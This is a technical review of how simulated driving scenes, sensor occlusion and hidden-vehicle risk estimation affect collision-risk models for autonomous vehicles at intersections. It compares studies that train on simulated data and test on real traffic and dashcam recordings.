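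Even with perfect recordings, crashes would barely affect the score. Collisions have a weight of 2/11 (about 0.18) under the original rules. If a recorded scene has no collision and a simulator's runs collide with probability p, the simulator loses about 0.18 × p, so one whose cars never crash loses nothing. A real car's chance of crashing in any 8 seconds is about 1 in 3.7 million. A simulator whose cars crash a thousand times too often would lose about 0.00005 points, far less than the 0.0008 gap between AutoWorld and RLFTSim.

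Montali and colleagues observe that several entries were designed to avoid collisions, which removes the distracted drivers and close calls found in real traffic. They also note that Waymo's data contain few such events, and they suggest adding more close calls from real driving or synthetic scenes that start in a dangerous position.

It is also hard to make vehicles in a learned simulator drive dangerously in a realistic way. Lu, Zhu and Wang's model has a separate setting for each of four aspects of driving, including speed and safety. Speed is easy to adjust because every moment of driving data contains information about it. Safety is harder to adjust because collisions and near misses are rare in the data, so the model produces average behaviour instead.

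The most direct test is to compare simulated drivers with real ones in the last seconds before a crash. Peng and colleagues did this for CrashSim and found that its drivers spent a smaller share of the sequence on emergency responses than real drivers did. Drone recordings and Waymo's benchmark contain too few crashes for this comparison.

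## What the vehicle's sensors can see

A simulator with perfectly realistic drivers can still produce a poor risk model, because it provides the position of every car, including those a real car's sensors can't detect. A network trained on these complete scenes learns that the crossing road is empty whenever the input contains no crossing car. On a real road, a building may be hiding the crossing car, and the network then returns a risk near zero shortly before a collision.

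Suppose a scene x consists of a visible part v and a hidden part h. The risk a real car can estimate is

$$P(C|v) = \int P(C|v,h)\,p(h|v)\,dh$$

where p(h|v) is the probability of each thing that may be hidden, given what the car sees. A network trained on complete scenes has learned P(C|v,h), so giving it only v amounts to assuming that nothing is hidden.

Real recordings can also include road users that a vehicle's sensors could not see. Drone video shows the whole junction, and Pourkeshavarz and colleagues note that the tracks in Waymo's and nuPlan's data come from offline processing, which lets a vehicle's track continue while the recording car cannot see it. Wulfe and colleagues also assumed full observation.

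### Range, angle of view, occlusion and lost tracks

Range is the simplest limit. In *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* (2025), simulated drivers receive no information from beyond 50 metres, which a car at 50 km/h covers in 3.6 seconds. Range hardly matters for the 2007 generator's 1.5-second window, because even a car at the speed limit of 80 km/h covers only 33 metres in that time.

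The angle of view matters more at a crossing, where cars come from the side. When the host is 10 metres from the crossing lane, a 110-degree camera sees 14 metres of the lane on either side, which a car at 50 km/h covers in about one second. A 140-degree camera sees 27 metres, or about two seconds of travel. SHRP 2's radar faces forward, and this limit kept many side collisions out of GSSM's test. The *Evaluation Framework for Sensor Configuration Impact on Deep Learning-Based Perception* (2025) found that camera angle made little noticeable difference to trajectory prediction, except that a 30-degree view gave the largest errors. But that study looked at lane changes, where the other car is mostly ahead.

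Occlusion depends on the surroundings as well as the sensor. Damerow, Puphal and colleagues (2018), in *Intersection Warning System for Occlusion Risks using Relational Local Dynamic Maps*, calculated how much of the road within 50 metres a car could see past the buildings during a drive of seven and a half minutes through 40 intersections. On average, the car could see about half of that road when it was 20 to 40 metres from an intersection, and nearly all of it within the last 5 metres. At some intersections the share dropped below a fifth. The calculation included only buildings, so parked cars, trees and other traffic would lower these figures.

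Tracking software can lose a car it has already found when something blocks the sensors' view. *Collaborative Trajectory Prediction via Late Fusion* (2026) simulates this by discarding detections of vehicles whose occlusion score exceeds 0.75. The tracker then extrapolates the vehicle's movement for a while and deletes the track after too many missed detections. In *BeyondSight* (Papais, 2026), a driving program called SparseDrive dropped a vehicle once another one hid it, and planned a route across the hidden vehicle's path. Papais's own program kept an estimate of the hidden vehicle and left more room. Memory helps less with a car that was never visible. In one example from *Don't double it* (2026), two models that infer hidden vehicles both missed a second car that they had not seen before.

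A generator can apply limits on range, angle and occlusion to each moment separately, but whether a track is lost depends on what the sensors detected earlier. The survey *Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Driving* (2025) notes that most prediction methods assume that past tracks contain no errors. But *EgoTraj-Bench* (2025) found that leading models for predicting pedestrians' movements from an overhead map became significantly worse when their input came from a first-person view.

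### Testing visibility with rays

Ray casting tests whether a straight line from the sensor reaches a road user. On a flat map, the program works through these steps:

1. It places the sensor at a point S and picks several points T on the other car, such as its corners.
2. It discards every T that lies beyond the sensor's range or outside its angle of view.
3. For each remaining T, it checks the line from S to T against every edge of every building and vehicle in between. For an edge from A to B, it solves

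$$S + t\,(T-S) = A + u\,(B-A)$$

4. If t and u both lie between 0 and 1, the edge blocks that line. The car counts as visible if at least one of its points has an unblocked line.

The equation has the solution

$$t = \frac{(A-S)\times(B-A)}{(T-S)\times(B-A)}, \qquad u = \frac{(A-S)\times(T-S)}{(T-S)\times(B-A)}$$

where p × q means p_x q_y − p_y q_x. Suppose the sensor is at (0, −20), in metres, the crossing car is at (30, 0) and a building's side wall runs from (5, −7) to (5, −40). Then t is 0.17 and u is 0.29, so the wall blocks the view a sixth of the way along the line.

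Damerow and colleagues compute the whole visible area at once. They start with a circle of 50 metres around the sensor and replace each building with its convex hull, the smallest shape without dents that contains it. Rays past the outermost corners of each hull mark the edges of the shadow behind it, and the visible area is the circle minus all the shadows. Using hulls makes the computation faster, but it fills in the notch of an L-shaped building, so the method can treat a piece of road as hidden when the car would see it.

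A flat map also treats a parked car as blocking the view at every height, but a sensor 2.3 metres above the ground can see the roof of one ordinary car over the roof of another. *OnCue* (Ma, Song and colleagues, 2026) uses this sensor height in its tests of driving programs. It limits the range to 80 metres and counts a road user as visible only after three frames in a row, 0.1 seconds apart, to avoid counting a glimpse through a gap.

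### A blocked corner

In this example, the host drives north along the line x = 0 towards a crossing lane along y = 0. The conflict point is (0, 0), and a car approaches it from the right at 50 km/h, or 13.9 metres per second. A building fills the corner on the right. Its side wall is 5 metres from the host's path and its front wall is 7 metres from the crossing car's path, so its corner is at (5, −7). For simplicity, the sensor is at the host's front bumper and the crossing car is a point.

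When the host is d metres from the conflict point, the last free line of sight touches the building's corner and meets the crossing lane at a distance of

$$\frac{5d}{d-7}$$

metres from the conflict point. A car beyond that distance is invisible.

| Host's distance from the conflict point | Crossing car first visible at | Time until it reaches the conflict point |
|---|---|---|
| 20 m | 7.7 m | 0.6 s |
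| 12 m | 12.0 m | 0.9 s |
| 10 m | 16.7 m | 1.2 s |
| 9 m | 22.5 m | 1.6 s |
| 8 m | 40.0 m | 2.9 s |

Driving from 20 to 10 metres away adds 9 metres of visible lane, and driving the next 2 metres adds another 23, which is why drivers at such corners creep forward.

The most dangerous car is the one that will reach the conflict point together with the host. With a host speed of v_h and a crossing speed of v_c, that car comes into view

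$$\frac{7}{v_h} + \frac{5}{v_c}$$

seconds before impact. At a host speed of 30 km/h this gives 1.2 seconds, when the host is 10 metres away. A driver who reacts after one second and brakes at 7 metres per second squared needs 13.3 metres to stop, so the crash is unavoidable by braking. At 20 km/h, the car appears when the host is 9 metres away, and the driver stops after 7.8 metres, just clear of the other car. The host's speed before anything is visible therefore decides the outcome. A risk model trained on complete scenes would return almost zero during that approach at either speed.

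### Hiding a car from the network without removing it

In their only sentence on visibility, Chinea and Parent write that their generator takes into account "visibility restrictions (i.e. sensors area coverage)" when it builds the graphs for the network. This presumably means that a remote vehicle outside the covered area gets no node. They mention laser scanners and a video camera on the host vehicle, but they report no sensor range or angle for the simulation and no buildings or other objects that block the view. Area coverage alone would not hide a car behind a building at the corner.

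Chinea and Parent also do not say whether the generator hides the car before or after it computes the label. If it checks for collisions in the complete scene and then removes the hidden car from the input, the network learns the average risk P(C|v). If it removes the car first, a collision with a hidden car gets the label "safe", and the network learns to be confident that scenes with hidden danger are safe. They write that the teacher function rates the finished pattern, which taken literally means that the car is removed first, but the function's collision check needs the paths of both cars.

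Deleting a road user that the car's sensors cannot see, instead of only hiding it from them, also removes the danger it poses. *DriveE2E* (2025), a benchmark that simulates intersections recorded by roadside sensors, reports driving scores before and after deleting every road user that the car's own cameras had not seen. The test became easier for two of the three driving programs. VAD's score rose from 62.3 to 64.2 and AD-MLP's from 29.0 to 29.9, while TCP's fell from 48.5 to 46.7.

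Even with the right order, the 2007 recipe would teach a misleading p(h|v), because every scene contains a second car. When no car is visible, one must be hidden, and more than half of the validation scenes were collisions. The network would therefore learn to predict a high collision risk whenever the view is empty. The training set also needs scenes in which the crossing road is actually empty, in the same proportion as in real traffic.

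The network also needs information about which part of the road is hidden from the sensors, because a graph without a second car looks the same whether the road is clear or out of view. At a single fixed intersection, a network might learn the blind spots from the host's position, but what it learned would not carry over to a junction with different buildings.

### Assuming that a car is there

The cautious way to handle a blind spot is to assume there is a car in it. Damerow and colleagues take roads and buildings from OpenStreetMap, compute the visible area and place one virtual car on each hidden lane that has right of way over the host vehicle. The virtual car starts at the hidden point closest to the intersection and drives at 40 km/h to the middle of the intersection, where it stops abruptly.

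The method needs the virtual car to stop suddenly in the middle because a car that kept moving could miss the host. At the blocked corner, with the host 20 metres away, the nearest hidden point is 7.7 metres from the conflict point. A car starting there would be through after 0.7 seconds, but a host at 30 km/h arrives after 2.4 seconds, so the two would not collide. A car starting further back would hit the host, and the stopped car represents all such cars.

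To turn the predicted paths into a risk, Damerow and colleagues use survival analysis, a branch of statistics that deals with the time until an event. The collision rate λ(s), at a time s in the future, rises as the predicted distance between the cars shrinks. The probability of a collision in a short interval δt at that time is the rate multiplied by the probability that nothing has happened before:

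$$\lambda(s)\;e^{-\int_0^s (\lambda_0+\lambda(s'))\,ds'}\;\delta t$$

where λ₀ is a constant background rate. They multiply this by an estimate of the collision energy, so unlike most models at intersections, theirs includes severity. The system then compares three options: keeping the speed, braking to stop at the line and accelerating to pass ahead. It warns the driver if keeping the speed is too risky and both other options would take at least 3 metres per second squared.

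In one recorded drive, the driver slowed for a corner with a blocked view, and the system gave no warning. In another, the car approached at 14 metres per second without slowing, and the system gave a warning about 3 seconds before a possible crash. The hidden lane was empty and the driver had priority, but Damerow and colleagues had withheld this priority from the system to create a dangerous case. The two drives show that the method can distinguish a careful approach from a careless one, but they don't measure how often it gives false alarms.

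The traffic on the crossing road gives a rough false-alarm rate if we assume that a collision requires a car to arrive within one particular second, that cars arrive at random and that nobody reacts. With 360 cars an hour, the probability of a car arriving in that second is 9.5%, so about nine in ten warnings would be false. With 18 cars an hour, it is 0.5%, and 199 of 200 warnings would be false. But the method misses a hidden car only if the map lacks the building that hides it or the car moves in a way the virtual car does not cover, for example much faster. Damerow and colleagues note that their virtual car does not represent pedestrians or cyclists.

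### Estimating the probability of a hidden car

Engineers can use the traffic figures directly instead of assuming the worst case. If a miss is as bad as 100 false alarms, Motro and colleagues' threshold for a warning is a collision probability of about 1%. A system that used these figures would then warn at the busy road but not at the quiet one, where it would miss the one dangerous car in 200 approaches.

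McGill, Rosman and colleagues (2019), in *Probabilistic Risk Metrics for Navigating Occluded Intersections*, build such an estimate for junctions without traffic lights. They divide each lane into short segments and add up the risk from all of them:

$$r = \sum_i P(E_i|C_i)\,P(C_i|O)$$

Here P(C_i|O) is the probability that segment i contains a car, given all observations O so far, and P(E_i|C_i) is the probability that such a car leads to an incident if the host goes now. An incident can be a collision, hard braking or an uncomfortably small gap. P(E_i|C_i) is 0 if the car is too far away to arrive before the host has cleared the junction, and 1 if the car is too close to stop comfortably. In between, it falls exponentially with distance, because a more distant driver has more time to notice the host.

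McGill and colleagues use Bayes' theorem to update the probability that each visible segment contains a car. They assume that the sensors report a car in 85% of occupied segments and 5% of empty ones. If the probability is 5% at first, one detection raises it to 47% and a second raises it to 94%. A first scan without a detection lowers it from 5% to 0.8%. Segments that are hidden or out of range are not updated, so their probability depends on the assumed traffic density.

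With the experiments' settings, the method is nearly as cautious as assuming the worst case. The host may go only if r is below 0.02, and under the assumed traffic, a fully hidden segment has a 5% chance of containing a car. One hidden segment within a car's stopping distance is therefore enough to make the host wait. It then creeps forward to see more, as a human driver would.

McGill and colleagues tested the risk method with one-tenth-scale model cars, turning left into a loop of six other cars behind virtual obstacles. They compared it with a rule that starts the turn as soon as the car detects a large enough gap. In the main trials, which included both self-driving and human-controlled cars, the risk method completed 40 of 50 turns without contact and the gap rule 28 of 40. This difference of ten percentage points is about one standard error, so it could easily be chance. The risk method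 also took about a second longer per turn. The gap rule's success depended heavily on tuning. At a lower traffic speed, it failed every time other cars were near, but with a larger required gap it succeeded in 80% of trials, against 70% for the risk method.

### Learning from masked scenes

A network can also learn p(h|v) from simulated scenes in which a program hides whatever the sensors would miss. Scenic, a programming language for describing random scenes, can produce such data. *3D Environment Modeling for Falsification and Beyond with Scenic 3.0* (Vin, Kashiwa and colleagues, 2023) gives an intersection example. The program places the host and a crossing car at random on their roads, with buildings along the crossing road and in the background. One line of the program requires that the host cannot see the crossing car until the distance between them is below 75. The output is a series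 of images, each labeled with whether the crossing car is visible.

Version 2 of the language only checked whether the corners of a car's bounding box were within the field of view, so it would label a car behind a building as visible. Users had to remove such images by hand. The new version casts rays in three dimensions to check whether an object is blocked from view. The labels suit a program that detects cars, but a risk model would also need a collision label.

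In *Learning A Unified Risk Map for Autonomous Driving in Partially Observable Environments*, Jia, Su and colleagues (2026) train a network to predict the risk from hidden cars. They place vehicles in the blind spots of recorded Waymo scenes, and a generative model moves them towards a conflict with the host vehicle. The network's input includes the visible area, described by the angle and length of each ray, so it can distinguish empty road from road hidden from view. A planner, the program that chooses the host's speed, then slows the host where the predicted risk is high.

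The table gives results on 100 recorded scenes with hidden vehicles. The minimum time-to-collision is an average over scenes, and the last column counts the 0.1-second time steps at which a collision was less than 3 seconds away.

| How the planner treats hidden cars | Minimum time-to-collision | Moments below 3 s |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores them | 3.6 s | 16.3 |
| Worst-case hidden cars limit its speed | 4.4 s | 10.6 |
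| Predicts the paths of hidden cars | 4.3 s | 14.4 |
| Risk network, recorded scenes only | 4.9 s | 10.0 |
| Risk network, with generated hidden cars | 7.7 s | 5.4 |

The generated cars clearly changed how the planner drove, but the table does not show whether it drove better. A planner that drove very slowly past every corner would score well on both measures. Jia and colleagues criticise worst-case methods for overestimating risk and driving too cautiously, but they report no travel time or distance, which are needed to confirm this.

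### Masked against complete scenes

Ma and colleagues measure the downsides of caution. They insert hidden pedestrians, cyclists and vehicles into Waymo recordings and control when each becomes visible. They run each test twice, once with the hidden road users masked and once with the obstacles made transparent. One set of tests contains only cases where their search found a safe manoeuvre with early visibility but none after the hidden road user appeared. The table shows the results for hidden vehicles with three versions of the Intelligent Driver Model.

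| Driver | Collisions, masked | Collisions, transparent obstacles | Distance in 4 s with no hidden vehicle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 100% | 3.7% | 62.7 m |
| Slower throughout | 11.1% | 2.3% | 36.7 m |
| Assumes hidden vehicles | 16.0% | 3.7% | 49.3 m |

The 100% figure reflects how Ma and colleagues chose the tests, and there were only 31 of them. Still, assuming that hidden vehicles were present prevented most of the collisions and reduced the distance travelled by a fifth, while driving slowly everywhere reduced it by two fifths.

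They also trained a planner called LatentDriver on examples of safe manoeuvres. In some examples, the planner had the masked view and the manoeuvre began when the hidden road user appeared. In others, it had the complete view and the manoeuvre began earlier. The next table compares three versions on 484 tests in which a safe response was still possible after the road user appeared, except that the distances cover all 644 tests.

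| Training data | Collisions | Safe responses | Too late for the test to count as a success | Distance in 8 s with no hidden road user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded driving only | 78.4% | 6.5% | 11.1% | 71.1 m |
| Plus masked and complete examples | 23.7% | 37.8% | 28.6% | 58.4 m |
| Plus masked examples only | 26.9% | 41.9% | 22.1% | 65.1 m |

Leaving out the complete examples raised the collision rate by 3 percentage points, but the planner hesitated less and drove further. This is probably because, in the masked view, braking early for a hidden car looks like braking for no reason. The planner also hesitated less in 148 recorded encounters without inserted road users. It stopped in 4 of them after training on recorded driving, in about 29 after training with both kinds of example, and in 21 after training with masked examples only. The smaller number of examples does not explain the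 change, because halving the share of mixed examples did not change the hesitation. But the complete examples also included harder cases, so the experiment cannot isolate the effect of the view.

LatentDriver's collision rate was almost the same with masked and transparent obstacles. Ma and colleagues attribute this to the planner's input, which covers a box of only 80 by 20 metres. If the box is centred on the car, it leaves out any crossing vehicle more than 10 metres to the side, even when nothing blocks the view.

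Another experiment supports matching the training view to the sensors. Many driving programs learn in simulation by copying a teacher that is given the exact position of every road user. *LEAD* (Nguyen, Fauth and colleagues, 2025) restricted the teacher to road users within the student's camera view. The student's driving score, which combines distance covered with penalties for infractions, rose from 22.5 to 34.1 on long routes and from 83.6 to 84.9 on short ones, while the teacher's own score hardly changed. The new teacher also drove more slowly at night and left more room at junctions, so the restricted view accounts for only part of the gain.

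*Pictura* (2026) compares a driver trained by self-play on camera views with one trained on complete information. The driver with complete information kept reacting to fully hidden cars, which it could not do on a real road. The camera-only driver slowed down before a hidden car came into view, as a careful person does at a blocked corner. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, which covers self-play cars developed for Tartu, likewise concludes that training must include occlusions and detection noise before the cars can work in practice.

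All these comparisons concern driving programs. None trains one copy of a collision-risk model on masked intersection scenes and another on complete ones, then counts each copy's missed cars and false alarms on masked scenes. A generator with a ray-casting test could produce both training sets from the same simulated crossings.

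## Whether training on simulated scenes helps on real data

A network that does well on simulated crossings can still fail on real traffic. Checking this requires training on simulated scenes and testing on real recordings, which few researchers have done for collision risk. Wulfe and colleagues tested their network on highway traffic, and Li, Zhong and colleagues tested theirs on conflicts from the 100-car study. Three other groups worked with dashcam video. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *Crash to Not Crash*, staged accidents in a video game. Zhao and colleagues trained their model in the CARLA simulator, and Guan, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from the Unseen*, combined real accident videos with ones from a generative model.

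| Study | Simulated training scenes | Real test data | Result | Intersections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wulfe and colleagues | 50,000 samples of single-lane traffic | TTC below 3 s on US Highway 101 | Simulation helped when real examples were few; real data alone won when they were many | None |
| Kim and colleagues | Accidents in a video game | Real accident clips | At least 18.5% fewer missed detections than with real training data | Unclear |
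| Zhao and colleagues | Eight pre-crash types in CARLA | Two sets of dashcam clips | Ahead of early methods, behind the best | In the simulation |
| Li, Zhong and colleagues | Traffic in the MetaDrive simulator | Conflicts from the 100-car study | Useless alone; helpful next to a small real set | In the simulation |
| Guan and colleagues | Generated accident videos | One set of dashcam clips | Better when added to real clips, worse when replacing them | In the simulation |

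### Highway traffic with inattentive drivers

Wulfe and colleagues began with a statistical model of traffic in one lane. It describes each car by seven variables: the distance to the car ahead, that car's speed, the difference in speed, the car's own length and width, and the attentiveness and aggressiveness of its driver. The model is a Bayesian network, in which the probability of each variable depends directly on only a few others. For a lane with L cars, the probability of a whole scene S is

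$$P(S) = P(S^{(1)})\prod_{i=2}^{L} P(S^{(i)}|S^{(i-1)})$$

The program samples the first car, then samples each following car based on the speed of the one ahead. Because the probabilities come from data, short gaps can go with low speeds. A generator that samples each quantity independently loses this link.

The simulated drivers follow the Intelligent Driver Model, which normally avoids collisions, so Wulfe and colleagues gave them a reaction time and lapses of attention. In each 0.1-second step, an attentive driver has a 5% chance of becoming distracted, and a distracted driver has a 30% chance of recovering. Distracted drivers keep their last acceleration until they recover. Drivers are therefore distracted a seventh of the time, in lapses that average a third of a second. About one lapse in 1,250 lasts longer than two seconds. Real drivers are probably distracted less often and for longer.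 The simulated drivers also react within 0.2 seconds when attentive, far faster than the average driver in PRISMA. Wulfe and colleagues expected driver models learned from data to capture human failures better.

### Drawing dangerous scenes more often

Even with distracted drivers, most simulated scenes end safely. Wulfe and colleagues therefore used importance sampling, which draws dangerous scenes more often than they occur and gives each one less weight to compensate. In every scene, one car comes from a second Bayesian network, Q, whose probabilities favor collisions, and the other cars come from the original model. If the altered car is number j, the scene's weight in training is

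$$w = \frac{P(S^{(j)}|S^{(j-1)})}{Q(S^{(j)}|S^{(j-1)})}$$

Suppose a dangerous starting position has a probability of 0.1% in the original model and 10% in Q. Among 10,000 scenes drawn from Q, about 1,000 have that starting position, each with a weight of 0.01. Together they count as much as the 10 or so that the original model would have produced, but the network trains on about 1,000 different examples.

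The cross-entropy method finds Q automatically by drawing scenes, simulating them, shifting the probabilities towards the scenes that led to the most collisions, and repeating. The resulting drivers were surprisingly careful, in that they were attentive at the start, slower than the car ahead and not very aggressive. This happened because Wulfe and colleagues counted only collisions 10 to 20 seconds after the start of a scene, and reckless drivers crash too early to count. A slow driver speeds up to close the gap, becomes distracted while accelerating and runs into the car ahead. Low aggressiveness also limits how hard that driver brakes. The method therefore found the scenes that are dangerous for these simulated drivers in this time window, and real collisions may begin quite differently.

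### Making the network ignore the difference between simulated and real scenes

Wulfe and colleagues expected simulated scenes to differ from real ones however carefully they built them, so they turned to domain adaptation, a family of training methods that reduce the harm from such differences. In the adversarial version, a first part of the network, M, turns each scene into a list of features. A second part predicts the risk from these features, and a third, the domain classifier D, estimates the probability that the scene was simulated. The classifier's error is

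$$\mathcal{L}_D = -E_{sim}\left[\log D(M(x))\right] - E_{real}\left[\log(1-D(M(x)))\right]$$

Training adjusts D to reduce this error. It also adjusts M to predict risk well and to increase the classifier's error, usually by minimising

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{pred} - \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_D$$

where λ sets the balance. If the training works perfectly, the classifier can only guess, and whatever the risk predictor learns from simulated features should also apply to real ones.

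The method works less well when the share of dangerous scenes differs between the two sources. Suppose half of the simulated scenes are dangerous, but only 5% of the real ones. If the features of both sources have the same distribution, then half of the real scenes must have features like those of the dangerous simulated scenes. At least 45% of the real scenes are then safe scenes with features like those of dangerous ones. The base-rate correction described for hand-specified scenes doesn't fix this, because it rescales the network's outputs without changing the features.

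Wulfe and colleagues also tried a milder variant that moves only the simulated features towards the real ones.

### From artificial roads to Highway 101

The researchers had no real recordings with enough collisions, so their first experiment used a simulation in place of real data. They put 70 cars on a circular single-lane track and ran each starting configuration 100 times. They turned the estimated risks in the training set into plain collision labels, as real recordings would provide, but kept the precise risks for validation. Networks that also learned from the importance-sampled scenes were always better at predicting risky cases. Domain adaptation worked best when the stand-in for real data contained few collisions, and mixing the two data sets worked best when it contained more.

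The second experiment used 45 minutes of real traffic recordings from a five-lane road, the Highway 101 part of NGSIM. The recordings contain no collisions, so the network had to predict whether a car's time to collision would fall below 3 seconds. About 5% of the samples met this condition, which Wulfe and colleagues considered common enough not to need importance sampling, so they generated 50,000 simulated samples with the simpler circular-track method. They therefore did not test the cross-entropy method or the altered Bayesian network on real data.

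Simulated data improved the predictions significantly when there were few real positive examples. As the number of real positive examples grew, the network trained only on real data became the best. Wulfe and colleagues attribute this to the harm done by forcing the features of simulated and real data to match, which eventually outweighs the benefit of extra examples. All the networks predicted poorly, though far better than guessing, which would give an average precision of 0.05.

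The test was also easier than a test on collisions would have been. The training and validation recordings came from the same stretch of road, and the network received estimates of each driver's habits that a real car would have to infer.

### Real and simulated comparisons

Li, Zhong and colleagues avoid the need for exact risk labels by training on pairs of moments. Their network receives the same 13 numbers about two road users as GSSM and returns a risk score R. If moment w is more dangerous than moment l, the training raises

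$$P(w \succ l) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(R(w)-R(l))}}$$

which is the probability that the model assigns to the correct order. Equal scores give 50%, and a difference of 2 gives 88%. An extra term ties the moments around impact to a fixed high score.

The pairs come from three kinds of comparison. In the first, both moments belong to the same conflict and the later one counts as more dangerous. In the second, one moment comes from a conflict and the other from ordinary driving. The third pairs a recorded moment with a more dangerous copy, made, for example, by shortening the gap or increasing the closing speed.

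Li, Zhong and colleagues trained one version of their model on real data from the 100-car study and tested it on unseen crashes from SHRP 2. At thresholds that catch at least 90% of dangerous sequences, it raised false alarms in 14.2% of safe sequences on average, against 23.5% for GSSM. Its average warning came 6.0 seconds before impact, against 2.6 for GSSM, with at least 90% of alarms justified for both models. On the 100-car data, its false alarm rate was 2.9% and its average warning time was 4.3 seconds. These results show transfer from one real data set to another and set a standard that simulated training data would have to meet.

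The early warnings may somewhat overstate the network's ability. The conflict sequences from the 100-car study start at least 4.5 seconds before impact, so an average warning of 4.3 seconds suggests that the alarm often sounds close to the start of the sequence. The safe sequences contain no hard braking, so the network could tell the two kinds of recording apart without estimating the danger.

Li, Zhong and colleagues generated the simulated pairs in MetaDrive, using ten road layouts and traffic settings that included crossroads, T-junctions, roundabouts and motorway ramps. All the cars followed the Intelligent Driver Model, and conflicts arose from the traffic rather than from a script. The researchers then used the 100-car data to test networks trained on these pairs. The score was one minus the average false-alarm rate at the thresholds described above.

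| Training pairs | Score | Average false-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated only | about 0.20 | about 80% |
| Small real set | 0.71 | 29% |
| Small real set plus simulated | about 0.84 | about 17% |

Li, Zhong and colleagues call the first result near chance. Random guessing would score 0.05 on this scale, so the network learned something from the simulated pairs, but an alarm that sounds in 80% of safe sequences is unusable. Adding simulated pairs to a larger real set made almost no difference.

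They also report that the average score rises from 0.655 with one source of pairs to 0.956 with all four. Much of that rise comes from counting the simulated pairs, which scored 0.20, among the single sources. The three real sources alone, at their largest training size, scored 0.909, 0.896 and 0.614, an average of 0.81.

The failure likely arises because simulated cars get into conflicts in different ways from real ones. Drivers in the Intelligent Driver Model respond mainly to the car ahead, so the simulated conflicts at a crossroads may come from drivers who ignore cross traffic. Errors in the tracked positions of real cars could also contribute, since the simulated data has no such errors. A wrong collision rate in the simulator is unlikely to explain the failure, because each pair only labels which of two moments is more dangerous. Unrealistic images cannot explain it, because the input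 is a list of numbers.

The version trained on both real and simulated pairs was never tested on SHRP 2, so its improvement has been shown only for conflicts from the study that supplied its real training data.

### Staged accidents against real dashcam clips

In video, simulated streets also look different from real ones. Kim, Lee and colleagues generated accidents in the game Grand Theft Auto V to train a network that recognises dangerous vehicles. They first labelled vehicles by what happened in the simulation. These labels were very noisy, probably because a vehicle on a dangerous course sometimes misses by chance, and the network performed poorly. They then took the vehicles' exact states from the game, predicted their paths with a standard motion model, and relabelled them based on those predictions.

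After the relabelling, the network missed at least 18.5% fewer dangerous vehicles than networks trained on real data when the time to collision (TTC) was between 1.6 and 1.8 seconds. The new labels are less affected by chance, but they depend on a motion model's forecast, much as TTC does, so errors in the forecast can make them wrong.

YouTubeCrash, the real counterpart of the game data, has 122 clips with accidents and 100 without, according to *What Demands Attention in Urban Street Scenes?*, a survey of road-safety data sets by Huang, Berrio and colleagues (2025). With so few clips, it is hard to train a network on real accidents or to measure a difference precisely. Huang and colleagues also note that the game data leave out crashes the game cannot reproduce, such as those caused by a sudden stop.

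Zhao and colleagues trained their model only on CARLA scenes, which included unprotected left turns and red-light running, and tested it unchanged on two sets of dashcam clips. The older methods they compared it with were trained on real clips. The first set, DAD, has 1,750 clips, of which 620 contain accidents, so random guessing would give an average precision of about 35%.

| Model | Average precision on DAD |
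|---|---|
| DSA, an early method | 48.1% |
| DSTA | 56.1% |
| Zhao and colleagues, CARLA only | 56.7% |
| Zhao and colleagues, with pretrained image models | 68.5% |
| Best competitor in their comparison | 69.2% |

A network trained only on simulated scenes matched methods trained on real accidents. Zhao and colleagues then improved it without changing its weights by adding information from two existing models, one that estimates depth and one that separates an image into objects. The 0.7-point difference from the best competitor is too small to mean much with 466 test clips. Leaving the turning scenes out of the simulated training data lowered the score on these real clips, which suggests that the simulated intersections helped.

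The second set, CCD, can't separate the methods, because even the oldest one scores 98.7%. The CARLA-trained network scored 99.2% on it.

The competitor with 69.2% is no longer the best on DAD. Guan and colleagues list two methods above 77% and report 85.8% for their own network, which was trained on real clips. The CARLA-trained network is about 17 points behind theirs, even after adaptation. Part of that gap may come from differences in network design, since the comparison cannot separate the effects of design and training data.

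### Adding generated accident videos

Guan and colleagues' generator has much in common with the 2007 checkpoint recipe. It starts from a map, usually of an intersection, a T-junction or a straight road, with possible start and end points for the cars. A language model then writes the paths of the cars in the accident. The paths must cross, and the collision must happen within 30 degrees of the camera's direction. People check the results and discard implausible ones. A driving program steers the cars not in the accident, and an image generator draws the video.

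Guan and colleagues enlarged DAD's training set by 40% with generated clips, or about 510 clips if they used the official split. For comparison, they enlarged it by 40% with real clips. In a further test, they replaced 40% of the real clips with generated ones.

| Training data | Average precision | Average warning time |
|---|---|---|
| Real clips | 85.8% | 4.11 s |
| Real clips plus generated clips | 90.1% | 3.71 s |
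| Real clips plus more real clips | 90.9% | 4.02 s |
| 40% of real clips replaced by generated ones | 83.8% | 3.40 s |

Adding generated clips raised the score by 4.3 points, compared with 5.1 points for adding real clips. Replacing real clips with generated ones lowered the score by 2 points, so generated clips are less useful than real ones but clearly more useful than no extra clips. The gains for other networks varied widely. DSTA rose from 56.1% to 76.5%, and ViViT-FE, the strongest of the older methods, rose from 78.8% to 82.1%.

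The shorter warning time may not be a drawback. Accidents in DAD begin about 4.5 seconds into a clip, so an average warning of 4.11 seconds means the alarm often sounds almost as soon as the clip starts. Guan and colleagues attribute this to networks reacting to recurring visual patterns in a small data set, and they interpret the later warnings as a sign that the network needs more evidence before raising an alarm.

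The generator copied the mix of weather and other conditions from the real data set so that the training clips would resemble the test clips. This is a sensible way to improve a score on DAD, which covers only one region, but the experiment doesn't show how much the extra clips would help elsewhere. *World Model-Based End-to-End Scene Generation for Accident Anticipation in Autonomous Driving* (2025), an earlier study by largely the same team, also reports that generated scenes improved accident prediction.

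Some studies of generated accidents never train a risk model. In *Causal-Entity Reflected Egocentric Traffic Accident Video Synthesis*, Li, Fang and colleagues (2025) turn ordinary dashcam video into accident video and edit existing accidents, for instance by replacing a pedestrian with a cyclist. They score the videos on image quality, on how well they match the written description, and on whether the new object appears where human drivers looked. Their model passed this last check 55.4% of the time, against 49.4% for the best earlier method. These scores don't measure whether a network would learn anything useful from the videos. The researchers list accident prediction as future work.

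### Different pictures and different behaviour

A simulated accident can differ from a real one in how it looks and in how the road users behave, and the two problems need different remedies. Zhao and colleagues addressed appearance by adding depth and object outlines, which look more alike in simulated and real video than colours and textures do. This raised the score by 11.8 points without changing any simulated driver, which is strong evidence that appearance caused much of the loss on DAD. The result does not show that the drivers were realistic, because the network may have learned to recognise a vehicle on a collision course, which requires little knowledge of how people react.

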